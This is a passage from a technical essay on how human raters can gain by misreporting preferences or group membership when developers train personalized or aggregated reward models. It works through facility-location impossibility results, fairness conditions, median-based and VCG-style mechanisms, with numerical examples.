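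A cap on how extreme a model can be offers some protection. Park and colleagues limit the length of each group's parameter vector. If no model in the five-rater example could exceed 1.7, Ana would no longer get a model of her own by reporting 5, because even that model would fit her report badly. The algorithm would group her with the raters at 1, and the model nearest to her true taste would be at 0, further away than if she had reported honestly.

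### One or two models

Economists and computer scientists study the same problem under the name facility location. A planner asks people where they live and then opens K facilities, such as clinics, along a road. Each person goes to the nearest facility, so the standard theory corresponds to raters who can choose freely among the trained models. A rule's *approximation ratio* is the largest possible ratio of the total distance people travel under that rule to the smallest possible total, assuming they report honestly.

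With one facility, the median report is strategyproof and has a ratio of 1, so it always minimizes the total distance. If the groups were fixed, replacing each group's average with its median would also stop Ana from pulling her group's result toward her by misreporting. Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021) observe in *Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances* that, with medians, an agent can gain from misreporting only by changing the groups.

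With two facilities, the best rule without randomness (a deterministic rule) puts them at the leftmost and rightmost reports. The people at the ends get what they want. Anyone in between can move a facility only by reporting a location beyond one of the ends, which pushes that facility further from her. But the rule can be very inefficient. Suppose one of 1,000 raters wants 0, another wants 1 and the remaining 998 want 0.1. The rule puts models at 0 and 1, so the distances from raters to their nearest models add up to 99.8. With models at 0.1 and 1, the total would be 0.1.

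The ratio in that example is 998, and in general it is n − 2 for n people. In *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, Fotakis and Tzamos (2012) prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better when n is at least 5. Any such rule with a bounded ratio either uses the two extremes or has a dictator, who always gets a facility at her reported location. Fullerton and colleagues note that the ratio still grows in proportion to n even if the rule lets people shrink their distance by up to a constant factor by misreporting.

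### Three or more models

For three or more facilities, Fotakis and Tzamos prove that no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a bounded ratio when the people are on a line and outnumber the facilities. *Anonymous* means the outcome depends on the reports and not on who made them.

Their proof for three facilities uses four people. Two are close neighbors, and the other two live far from them and from each other. A rule with a bounded ratio must make the neighbors share a facility. If it puts that facility at the right-hand neighbor's location, the left-hand neighbor's menu has a gap around her own location. Fotakis and Tzamos move both neighbors to the left edge of the gap, a tiny distance apart, and show that a strategyproof rule must then give each of them a facility. That leaves at most one facility for the other two people, who may live any distance apart, although the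 best placement would put everyone at or very near a facility.

With three or more models, a developer can get a strategyproof rule by fixing the models before collecting any reports, or by placing them at fixed percentiles of the reports. But neither approach has a bounded ratio. If raters cluster tightly at three levels that the fixed models or percentiles miss, three well-placed models would satisfy everyone almost perfectly, but these rules don't choose them.

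The theorem also covers squared distances, because a method that always comes within a bounded factor of the best fit for squared distances also does so for ordinary distances. So some rater can sometimes gain by misreporting under any deterministic clustering method that has such a bound, treats raters alike, forms at least three groups and lets raters choose their models.

### Groups that are far apart

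The impossibility proof depends on groups that a single report can rearrange, so clearly separated groups might offer some protection against misreporting. Fotakis and Patsilinakos call a set of locations γ-stable if moving neighboring locations closer together by a factor of up to γ never changes the best grouping. When γ is at least 2 + √3, or about 3.7, the gap between neighboring groups is wider than either group.

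They prove that under this condition, placing a facility at each group's median is strategyproof, but only if no group has a single member. The rule must also open no facilities when the reports contain a single-member group or lack clear gaps. Otherwise, people can gain by misreporting even when the gap between groups is very wide. In one of their examples, a person at the edge of a group reports a location so remote that it gets its own facility. The two real groups then merge, and the median of the merged group is almost exactly where she lives.

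Regrouping the raters instead of refusing to train is not enough to prevent misreporting. If the developer in the five-rater example required at least two members per group, Ana's report of 5 would be grouped with one of the reports of 1. The other three reports would average 0.33, which is even closer to Ana's 0.4 than the 0.5 she got before.

When γ is at least 5, placing each facility at a randomly chosen member's location is strategyproof, even with single-member groups, and has a ratio of 2. But when γ is below √2, the impossibility result for three or more facilities applies again. It is unclear whether raters of AI answers form such distinct groups. The two group models that Shashidhar and colleagues trained were only slightly more accurate than a pooled model, which is little evidence of a wide gap between the groups.

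### Choosing models by lottery

Randomness makes better rules possible because a rater who misreports can't be sure which models will result. In *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, Ma and Peng (2026) study a rule that draws two reports, with each pair's probability proportional to the distance between them, and places a model at each. In the five-rater example, honest reports give models at 0 and 1 with probability 67 percent, at 0.4 and 1 with 20 percent, and at 0 and 0.4 with 13 percent. Ana's average distance from the nearer model is 0.27. If she reports 5, the rule never places a model at her true position, 0.4, and often places one at 5, where it is useless to her, so her average distance rises to 0.47.

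A mixture of this rule and an older one has a ratio of 11/3 (about 3.67). Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, adjusts the mixture to reduce the ratio to about 3.52 on a line. For three facilities, Jia uses a rule that draws three reports with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between them. This rule is strategyproof and has a ratio of 6. Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Anchoring for Truthfulness*, present a similar rule that has a ratio of 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered that rule and proved it strategyproof. Both rules can be manipulated when there are four or more facilities.

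The guarantees extend to any number of facilities if people are bound by their reports. In earlier work, Fotakis and Tzamos analyzed a lottery in which anyone whose report becomes a facility has to use that facility. If such a lottery drew Ana's report of 5, she would have to use an assistant at 5, much as she would under assignment by data.

| Number of models | Kind of strategyproof rule | Best known ratio on a line |
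|---|---|---|
| One | Deterministic | 1 |
| Two | Deterministic | n − 2 |
| Two | Randomized | About 3.52 |
| Three or more | Deterministic and anonymous | None is bounded |
| Three | Randomized | 6 |
| Four or more | Randomized | n |
| Any number K | Randomized, with selected raters bound to their own reports | At most 4K |

### From locations to reward models

These results apply most directly when raters differ in only one respect, each has an ideal level, and all can choose freely among the trained models. But real reward models have many dimensions, and even for a single facility, no rule in three-dimensional space is anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto optimal, according to *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023). (An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody.) The practical loss may be modest, because Ma and Peng report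 that taking the median of each coordinate separately has a ratio of at most 1.547.

Fotakis and Tzamos find that no deterministic strategyproof rule for placing two facilities has a bounded ratio, even for three people on three roads that meet at a point. Ma and Peng's lottery for two facilities works in any number of dimensions, but the proofs for three facilities apply only to a line. The version that binds selected raters to their reports works for any number of facilities in any space.

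When raters compare answers, Ana can't report a location of 5, but she may still be able to get a model of her own. Suppose five raters each compare a formal answer with a casual one 100 times. Two pick the formal answer 40 times, two pick it 60 times, and Ana would honestly pick it 48 times. She wants a model that matches her tastes. If she is honest, a two-group model puts her with the first pair and predicts that she prefers the formal answer 43 percent of the time. If she picks it every time, the best fit gives her a model of her own and merges the other four at 50 percent. She is then better off if she can choose the merged model, because 50 is closer to 48 than 43 is. This wouldn't work if the two pairs picked the formal answer 0 and 100 percent of the time, because Ana couldn't pick it more or less often than all the others.

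Noise gives raters another reason to misreport, even when the groups' models are already fixed. Suppose one model predicts formal choices 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. A rater whose true rate is 30 percent makes five comparisons. Answering honestly, she has a 16 percent chance of picking the formal answer at least three times, in which case assignment by data gives her the wrong model. She can remove that risk by picking the casual answer every time. With 25 comparisons, the risk from answering honestly is below 2 percent. Letting raters choose their model removes this motive, since she can switch if she gets the wrong one.

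Noise also makes lotteries less attractive. Most of the randomized rules above place each facility at one person's report. For a developer, that would mean training a model for hundreds of people on one rater's few comparisons, which loses the noise reduction that the groups were formed to provide. The guarantees also hold only on average over the draw, and only for raters whose dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, so they don't cover a rater who minds one large miss more than several small ones.

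## False claims of group membership

When raters declare their groups, the developer relies on each rater's stated age or profession instead of inferring her group from her choices. A rater can then move to another group by misstating either, but not by exaggerating her preferences.

Raters may lie about their group to use a model meant for another group or to influence how a model is trained. A paralegal may say she is a lawyer to use the lawyers' model. A 30-year-old campaigner may say he is over 60 to change the model that older people get, or because the developer gives older raters extra weight in a shared model. Because the lies take effect at different stages, a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

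### Two conditions for an honest answer

Suppose that the developer has already trained the models, and a claim only decides which one a person gets. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, study this case for medical predictions. They compare the personalized predictions with those of a generic model, trained on the same people without information about their groups. Write R_g(h) for the error rate of model h among members of group g, h_g for the model that a person gets by claiming to belong to g, and h₀ for the generic model. They set two conditions:

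Rationality: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g

Envy-freeness: R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′) for every pair of groups g and g′

If rationality fails, some group would do better by withholding its membership, and if envy-freeness fails, some group would do better by claiming to be another. Suriyakumar and colleagues state as a proposition that when both conditions hold, each person will report her group truthfully, because this minimizes her expected error. This is the same menu condition as before, with the trained models as the menu.

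Both conditions come from *Fairness without Harm*, in which Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) trained a separate classifier on each group's data. Their version was slightly weaker, as they promised only that the majority of each group would choose to report truthfully.

An example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, with a disease added for concreteness, shows how a model can violate both conditions. The disease affects all 25 young men and all 25 older women in a dataset, but none of the 24 young women or 27 older men. The personalized model has one adjustment for sex and one for age, but none for combinations of the two. It makes the fewest errors by predicting the disease for everyone except the older men, which is wrong for the 24 young women. A generic model that predicts the disease for nobody is wrong about 50 people. A young woman can get the right prediction by withholding her age and sex,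 or by claiming to be an older man.

### Groups that lose by answering

The same thing can happen with real patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, with and without information about age and sex.

| Group | People | Error, generic model | Error, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
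| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Personalization reduced the overall error rate by one percentage point but raised the rate for men under 30 and women over 60. Both groups would have done better by withholding their age and sex. The increase was only one or two errors among the 49 young men and about three among the 123 older women. These errors were on the training data, but Suriyakumar and colleagues saw the same effects on test data.

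They then examined six clinical datasets. In four of them, the standard method, a logistic regression with one adjustment per category, produced a statistically significant violation of the conditions for at least one group. In a further study of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, men whose race was recorded as "other" would have lowered their error rate by 5.6 percentage points by reporting any other race.

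A developer can fix a rationality violation by giving the affected group the generic model. Training a separate model for each group sometimes helps too, but it can leave small groups with too little data. In one intensive-care dataset, separate models increased errors by 10 percent for HIV-positive patients over 30.

It is also hard to tell whether the conditions hold. Ustun and colleagues prove that they hold with high probability if each group is large enough. But with six groups, 1,000 candidate classifiers, 95 percent confidence and a gap of three percentage points between a group's own model and the next best, their formula requires more than 500,000 people per group. Such formulas are conservative, and smaller samples may often be enough. However, in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) prove that any test for such gains has a minimum error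 rate, which depends on the sizes of the groups, the number of personal attributes and the size of the gain. They found that in some real datasets, no test could reliably show whether every group benefited. Adding attributes soon makes this worse, since ten yes-or-no questions divide people into 1,024 groups.

These are medical predictions, and a diagnosis can be correct even if nobody agrees with it. For a reward model, the closest equivalent of the error rate is how often it wrongly predicts which answer a rater prefers.

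### Members unlike their group

Both conditions concern group averages, but a person may know that she differs from her group's average. A 65-year-old who shares the tastes of most people under 30 may do better with their model, even if her own age group as a whole would do worse with it. The proposition holds for someone who knows of nothing that sets her apart from her group.

The problem can affect more than a few unusual members. Suppose a developer trains one model for lawyers and one for teachers, and sets each model's formality to the average level its group wants. Four of the five lawyers want a level of 6 and the fifth wants 1. All five teachers want 5.5.

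| Model | Formality | Distance from the four lawyers at 6 | Distance from the lawyer at 1 | Lawyers' average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Generic | 5.25 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 4.06 |
| Teachers' | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |

Measured by squared distance, the lawyers do best on average with their own model, and the teachers get exactly what they want from theirs, so both conditions hold. Four of the five lawyers would still do better by claiming to be teachers. If the developer used each group's median instead, those four would get exactly what they want, but the fifth lawyer would then prefer the teachers' model.

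Ustun and colleagues' promise about majorities is more reliable for the yes-or-no predictions they study. A lower error rate in those predictions means the model is right about more people, so those who would gain by switching can't outnumber those who would lose. Satisfaction with an assistant comes in degrees, so one very dissatisfied member can outweigh several slightly dissatisfied ones in the average, and a model can have the better average even when most members would gain by switching.

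Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, instead require that no individual prefer anyone else's outcome to their own. They reject fairness conditions for whole groups because these can still allow individuals to be treated unfairly. They note that giving everyone their favorite outcome satisfies the individual condition when one person's outcome doesn't use up another's. A developer with a fixed set of trained models could do this by letting each user choose any of them, whatever her profession. The paralegal could then use the lawyers' model without saying anything false.

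Letting users choose their model doesn't work when the developer wants to keep some people away from one. A 15-year-old may claim to be 18 because the adults' model discusses subjects that the teenagers' model avoids. That restriction is deliberate, so making the teenagers' model better at predicting his preferences won't remove his reason to lie. A user who falsely claims to be a doctor to get detailed advice about drug doses has a similar motive.

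### Letting people withhold

People who don't want to reveal their group need an alternative to lying. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) design systems that let people withhold this information. Those who do get predictions that are, on average for their group, at least as accurate as the generic model's. The systems ask for a personal fact only if revealing it improves the expected accuracy for the people it describes.

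The simplest version offers a choice between the generic model and full personalization. A sequential version requests one fact at a time and shows the expected gain from each answer. In one intensive-care example, the system showed HIV-positive patients over 30 that revealing their age would reduce their error by 21.5 percent. Younger HIV-positive patients would have gained nothing from revealing their age, so the system didn't request it.

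Joren and colleagues use a version of the disease example. When people can withhold personal data, the group that the personalized model gets wrong switches to the generic model, and the number of errors falls from 24 to zero. The systems with several reporting options had the best overall accuracy on all six clinical datasets tested. On one dataset of heart patients, the sequential system reduced the error rate from 21.4 to 10.2 percent while requesting 83 percent of the personal data. Much of the improvement came from choosing among many models, which a developer could also do without letting anyone withhold data. The researchers assumed that people would reveal a fact whenever they gained by it, but real patients may not.

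Economists call a system incentive compatible when no one can do better by lying than by telling the truth. Joren and colleagues use the term to mean only that a truthful answer is better than no answer. Suppose nurses would have an error rate of 30 percent with the generic model, 25 percent with the nurses' model and 20 percent with the doctors' model. Nurses would do better by truthfully reporting their group than by withholding it, but they would do best by claiming to be doctors. A developer who wants to prevent this also needs envy-freeness.

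Guessing missing information is a poor substitute for letting people withhold it. When Joren and colleagues inferred people's groups from their other data, some groups did significantly worse than with the generic model in five of the six datasets. They also warn against retraining only on people who answer, because those who withhold may be different. If most older users decline to state their age, a model for older people will reflect the few who state it.

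### Influence in a small group

A false claim can also change what other people get. The paralegal may do this unintentionally if the developer later trains the lawyers' model on her feedback. The campaigner does it on purpose, and he has more influence when the group is small.

Suppose n raters have an average report of m. If one more rater joins them and reports r, the average becomes

m + (r − m)/(n + 1)

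A rater who falsely claims to belong to a group of 20 moves the group's average by 1/21 of the distance between that average and her report. In a group of 200, she moves it by 1/201 of the distance. If the developer combines the groups into one model, her influence also depends on how much weight each group gets.

| What the developer trains | Newcomer's weight if she joins the 20 | Newcomer's weight if she joins the 200 |
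|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each group | 1/21 | 1/201 |
| One model in which both groups count equally | 1/42 | 1/402 |
| One model in which every rater counts equally | 1/221 | 1/221 |

In a model that counts the two groups equally, each of the 20 people in the smaller group has a weight of 1/40 before she joins, and each of the 200 in the larger group has a weight of 1/400. A member of the smaller group therefore has ten times as much influence as a member of the larger one.

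Suppose 20 raters are over 60 and want a formality level of 4, while 200 are younger and want 6. If both groups count equally, the model's level is 5. Ana is 35 and wants 10. If she joins the younger group, the level rises to 5.01. If she claims to be over 60, it rises to 5.14, an increase about 14 times as large. The increase is larger partly because the older group is smaller and partly because its average is further from what Ana wants. She reports her preferences truthfully, so a check for exaggeration would find nothing wrong.

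A developer might count the groups equally to stop the younger raters from outvoting the older ones, but this gives younger raters a reason to pose as older. If 20 of them did so, they would make up half of the group the rule was meant to protect. Counting every rater equally removes this motive but leaves the older raters with 9 percent of the total weight. A rule that maximizes the reward of the worst-off group can give a small group even more influence than counting the groups equally does.

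Group sizes in real data can differ tenfold. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared pairs of language models. In the part of the data that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses, the number of votes per ethnic group ranges from 1,392 to 14,266. If every group counted equally, one vote from the smallest group would weigh as much as about ten from the largest. Petrova and colleagues instead adjust their results to match census data. Such an adjustment generally gives more weight to raters from groups underrepresented in the sample, so it can also create a motive to falsely claim membership in those groups, though a weaker one.

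Pay could also give raters a reason to lie. HUMAINE recruited separately for 22 demographic groups, and participants could join the comparisons for every group they belonged to. Someone could have gotten extra paid work by falsely claiming to belong to a group that still needed people.

Organizers of citizens' assemblies face a closely related problem. They choose a panel at random from volunteers, subject to quotas on self-reported characteristics. Suppose a panel of ten needs five rural members, and only five of the 100 volunteers are rural. Those five are certain to get seats, while each of the 95 city dwellers has a 5 percent chance. A city dweller who claims to be rural raises her chance to 83 percent. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that volunteers who guess which characteristics the selection algorithm needs can sometimes raise their chance to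 100 percent. It proposes judging algorithms partly by how much a volunteer can gain this way. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) also treats roughly equal chances of selection as a protection against manipulation.

Some research on strategic behavior leaves out false claims of group membership. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) tries to minimize errors for the worst-off group when people game a classifier. In its model, people can change their other characteristics at a cost, but not their group.

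### Favoring designated or poorly represented raters

A developer can also favor some raters by asking them more questions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can afford human answers to only a fifth of the comparisons needed for training. A language model predicts the remaining answers from each person's profile. Every comparison counts equally in training, so asking a person a question replaces a predicted answer with her own.

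Their method repeatedly picks the question with the highest priority, which is approximately proportional to

(expected improvement) × (person's weight) × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The expected improvement is the estimated error in the guess that a human answer would replace. The weight is higher for members of groups the developer designates as important. Current accuracy measures how well the training labels, both human and guessed, represent the person's preferences. When ρ is below 1, people whose preferences the labels represent poorly get higher priority.

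Ding and colleagues tested the method on fictional people with synthetic preferences, designating a random tenth of them as the target group. When they doubled the target group's weight and set ρ to 1, its members received over a third of the questions. The accuracy of their labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while average accuracy across the whole population fell. Both effects were smaller when ρ was −5. With that setting, a person in the worst-represented tenth of one dataset started with about 25 percent more priority than an average person, other things being equal. Doubling a person's weight raises their priority by 100 percent, so in these tests being designated increased priority more than being poorly represented did.

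The researchers fixed the profiles and the target group in advance, so nobody could lie about them. The claim that real raters would have a reason to lie is an inference from the formula. If a tenth of the people get a third of the questions, each of them answers about 67 percent of their own comparisons, while each of the others answers about 15 percent of theirs. Ding and colleagues give the example of an educational assistant that favors students who like guided questions over those who prefer brief answers. A student who prefers brief answers could claim to like guided questions, then choose the brief answer whenever the developer asks.

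The lie would also hurt her, because the language model would predict the remaining third of her answers from a false profile. Those predictions would be based on her liking guided questions, and they would count against her. If she were honest, the model would predict 85 percent of her answers, but from a true profile. She gains by lying only if her extra answers help her more than the false predictions hurt her.

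Raters could not get more questions in these experiments by giving false answers, because the method chose all its questions before seeing any answers. They would have to change their profiles to appear poorly represented. A system that updated its estimates after each answer might also reward raters for giving surprising answers.

### How much a stated group reveals

A paralegal gains little by claiming to be a lawyer if the lawyers' reward model is almost the same as everyone else's. How much the models differ depends partly on how well people's stated characteristics predict their ratings, and the evidence on that is mixed.

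In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individuals rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They used five datasets with 2,614 raters in total. For raters who also appeared in the training data, information about age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but an identification number for each rater improved them far more. For new raters, the demographic information barely helped. Most of its apparent value came from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, which let the model recognize them as individuals.

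*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) finds more demographic structure. Its model places raters close together if they label texts similarly. Among raters of hate speech, white and nonwhite raters formed distinct regions, and income groups were partly separated. Raters of toxic comments showed a pattern by education. Demographics can still predict a person's individual ratings poorly, because groups that differ on average can overlap heavily.

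In HUMAINE, model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether demographics are enough to personalize an assistant. It invited 530 people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier to talk to several models without knowing which was which. A model that received only a description of the user's demographics was rated 52 out of 100 on average. One that also received a summary of the user's earlier preferences averaged 59, and one fine-tuned on those preferences averaged 65. Part of the difference was due to length, since the models that relied on written descriptions gave shorter answers. A model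 fine-tuned on everyone's preferences together was rated only about 1.5 points lower than the personally fine-tuned one.

If demographics predict so little, few people would gain much by lying to get another group's model. But this doesn't weaken the campaigner's motive, because his extra influence comes from the group's size and the weight the developer gives it. Even if older and younger raters had identical tastes on average, he could still have ten times the influence by joining the smaller group.

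### Verification and privacy

Weak demographic patterns also make false claims hard to detect. If older people's ratings vary as much as everyone else's, a developer can't use ratings to identify a campaigner who falsely claims to be older. Where the patterns are strong, the developer could flag raters whose choices don't fit their stated group, but this would also flag honest raters, such as a 65-year-old who shares younger people's tastes. Excluding her would make the group look more uniform than it is.

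Checking documents is more reliable for some categories than for others. A developer could look up a lawyer in a public register, but confirming an age may require an identity document, and no document proves a person's political views. The information can also be sensitive, and Suriyakumar and colleagues note that a person can be harmed if their HIV status leaks. They recommend that developers who collect race only to measure performance say so and state that they won't use it to personalize predictions.

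Users seem to prefer systems that don't depend on information about their group membership. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that learn from their stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100 on average. Methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history averaged 53.

Verification can increase the influence of the people who pass it. If half of a group of 20 refuse to show identification, one more verified member moves the group's average 1/11 of the way to her report, instead of 1/21. Those who refuse may also have different preferences from those who agree, particularly if they distrust the company.

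*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) looks for groups that would each prefer their own model, without collecting sensitive characteristics. Raters therefore have no such characteristics to lie about, but an algorithm that infers groups from their feedback gives them the other incentives to misreport that learned groups create.

A developer needs proof of group membership only from people who want a restricted model and from raters whose claimed group would give their feedback extra weight. Someone who just wants to use the lawyers' model doesn't need to prove they're a lawyer if the model is open to all.

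## Combining personal rewards into one model

A developer may want one model for everybody even after learning what each rater prefers. A government information service, for example, should probably give every citizen the same answer about taxes. The developer can fit a separate reward to each rater and then combine these rewards into one. But Ana no longer gets the model her own reports describe, so she again has a reason to misreport, to pull the shared model toward what she prefers.

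### How far one opinion can move the result

Park and colleagues' minimum rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Suppose one rater honestly puts two answers at 60–40 and everyone else puts them at 20–80. That rater can make the combined result 60–40 by reporting 87–13.

She could get any other result too. If she reports a probability p of at least 0.2 for the first answer, the rule gives that answer a probability of

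0.2 / (1.2 − p)

This rises from 20 percent at p = 0.2 to 100 percent at p = 1, and lower reports produce the results below 20 percent. Her menu, like everyone else's, therefore contains every possible result, even if a million people disagree with her. After her misreport, one member of the majority can restore 20–80 by reporting about 3 percent for the first answer. If the two sides keep responding to each other, the lowest reported probability for each answer approaches zero, and eventually the rule has to divide zero by zero.

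The minimum rule is one extreme of a family. Park and colleagues give each answer a combined probability proportional to

( Σᵢ Pᵢ(answer)^α )^(1/α)

where Pᵢ is the probability that rater i reports. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, values near 0 give the geometric mean, and very negative values give the minimum. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and rewards share a common scale, each of these rules is equivalent to a rule for merging rewards. The geometric mean corresponds to the average reward, and the minimum corresponds to the lowest reward.

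The table shows three of these rules applied to ten raters. Nine raters put the first answer at 20 percent, and the tenth's honest report is 60 percent.

| Rule | Result if everyone is honest | What the tenth rater must report to get 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 33% | 87% |
| Geometric mean | 23% | 99.99999% |
| Average | 24% | Impossible; the most she can get is 28% |

Averaging raters' preference probabilities limits each rater's influence because no one can report more than 100 percent. Averaging their rewards has no such limit, although a rater would need millions of comparisons to demonstrate an extreme preference. Using the lowest reward any rater assigns gives a lone dissenter the most influence, which also makes a lone false report most effective.

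### Lying about something she doesn't care about

Kleine Buening and colleagues use small examples to show that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under two methods from 2024. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes the raters' total reward while allowing for estimation error. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater. The examples assume enough data to eliminate estimation error.

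Suppose answer A scores 0.5 for formality and 0.5 for brevity, while answer B scores 0.75 for formality and 0 for brevity. Ana cares only about formality and gives it a weight of 1. In the example where the developer maximizes total reward, Ben cares only about brevity and gives it a weight of 1. In the MaxMin-RLHF example, he gives formality and brevity a weight of 0.5 each.

| What the method maximizes | Weight Ana claims for brevity | A's score | B's score |
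|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0 (the truth) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total reward | −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Lowest reward | 0 (the truth) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0.375 |

Ana claims to dislike brevity but doesn't exaggerate her taste for formality. Her misreport changes the winner from A to B under both methods and raises her true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. If MaxMin-RLHF can mix the two answers, it gives B 57 percent of the time after her misreport, and she still gains.

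A single rater can also do great damage for a tiny gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with a construction, described here for ten raters. The method accepts weights of up to 9. Nine raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else, while the tenth, Ana, gives formality a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy. Answer B is inaccurate and scores 0.01 for formality, but it scores almost 1 for rhyme, which no rater cares about.

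If everyone is honest, A's total is 8.91 and B's is 0.01. If Ana claims to care only about rhyme and gives it a weight of 9, B's total rises to almost 9 and B wins. Ana gains 0.01, and each of the other nine loses 0.99.

### The cost of ruling out misreports

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, however much data it has.

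The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem. The problem has one question with many candidate answers, which raters can rank in any order. Each rater's favorite is worth 1 to her, her second choice is worth slightly less than 1, and the rest are worth almost nothing. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule without randomness must either have a dictator or choose between only two answers. Suppose there are ten raters and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The rule picks the dictator's favorite, which has a total reward of about 1, although her second choice has a total of almost 10. A rule limited to two answers does even worse when all ten raters prefer a third.

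The bound also applies to lotteries. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules limited to two answers. Suppose each of the ten raters has a favorite that nobody else likes, and all ten have the same second choice. That second choice has a total of almost 10, but no dictator would pick it. A rule limited to two answers might, but if there are enough candidates, the lottery will rarely select a rule that includes that answer.

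The bound depends on having many candidate answers. If rewards are never negative, picking one of m answers at random achieves on average at least 1/m of the best total, or half when there are two answers, and no rater can manipulate the draw. A language model can produce far more replies than it has raters, so a random pick gives it no useful guarantee unless the developer limits the candidates.

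### Taking the median of each weight

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights to her own comparisons. (These are the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs.)
2. Find the range of weights that her comparisons make plausible.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every plausible combination of raters' weights.
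4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The main assumption is that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Suppose the raters' weights are known exactly and Ana likes formality. If the median weight on formality is positive, she already has what she wants. If it is negative, claiming a larger positive weight doesn't change the median, because her weight is already above it, and claiming a negative weight can't make the median positive.

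The argument fails when including one feature means leaving out another. Suppose a short answer has room for formal phrasing or citations, but not both, and the developer chooses whichever has the higher median weight.

| | Formality | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true weights | 2 | 3 |
| Ben's weights | 4 | 1 |
| Cleo's weights | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median if Ana is honest | 2 | 1.5 |
| Median if Ana claims 0 for formality | 1 | 1.5 |

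Ana prefers citations to formality, and she gets them by understating her taste for formality. If an answer could be formal and include citations, the policy would give her both, and she would have no reason to lie.

A drift penalty also weakens the protection, because it makes the size of the median matter as well as its sign. Suppose Ana's weight on a formal answer is 1, and two other raters' weights are 3 and −1. With τ = 1 and an even reference policy, the median is 1 and the model answers formally 73 percent of the time. If Ana claims 3, the median becomes 3 and the model answers formally 95 percent of the time. Claiming more than 3 has no further effect, because the median stays at 3.

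Even without a penalty, the method is only approximately strategyproof because comparisons are noisy. As with learned groups, a few honest choices can give the wrong impression by chance, and Ana can prevent this by always picking the answer she usually prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound what any misreport can gain her:

gain ≤ C · κ · √( (d + ln(k/δ)) / n )

Here C is a constant, d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling n halves the bound. The factor κ is larger when a rater's comparisons reveal less about some of the policies that training could produce. The data have to cover all of these policies because a misreport could lead to any of them, whereas guarantees of quality usually depend only on how well the data cover the best policy.

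If everyone is honest, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

C · √( d·ln(k/δ)/k ) + C · k · κ* · √( (d + ln(k/δ))/n )

where κ* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. With ten times as many raters, the first term falls by a factor of about three, but the second rises tenfold unless each rater makes about 100 times as many comparisons.

The first term exists because the method uses medians, while the goal is to maximize average reward. It shrinks with more raters only if their weights are balanced around the average. Suppose 60 percent of raters give formality a weight of −1 and 40 percent give it 3. The average weight is 0.6, so a formal model would produce more total reward, but the median stays at −1 however many raters join in the same proportions.

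### Charging raters for their influence

Park and colleagues keep the aggregation rule and charge each rater for the effect of her report on the others. Their rule picks the result x that minimizes the total distance, Σⱼ d(Pⱼ, x), from the reported opinions. Rater i then pays

cᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ d(Pⱼ, x) − minₚ Σⱼ≠ᵢ d(Pⱼ, p)

The first sum is the others' total distance from the actual result, and the second is the smallest total they could have had without her. This adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, in which each bidder pays for the loss she causes others.

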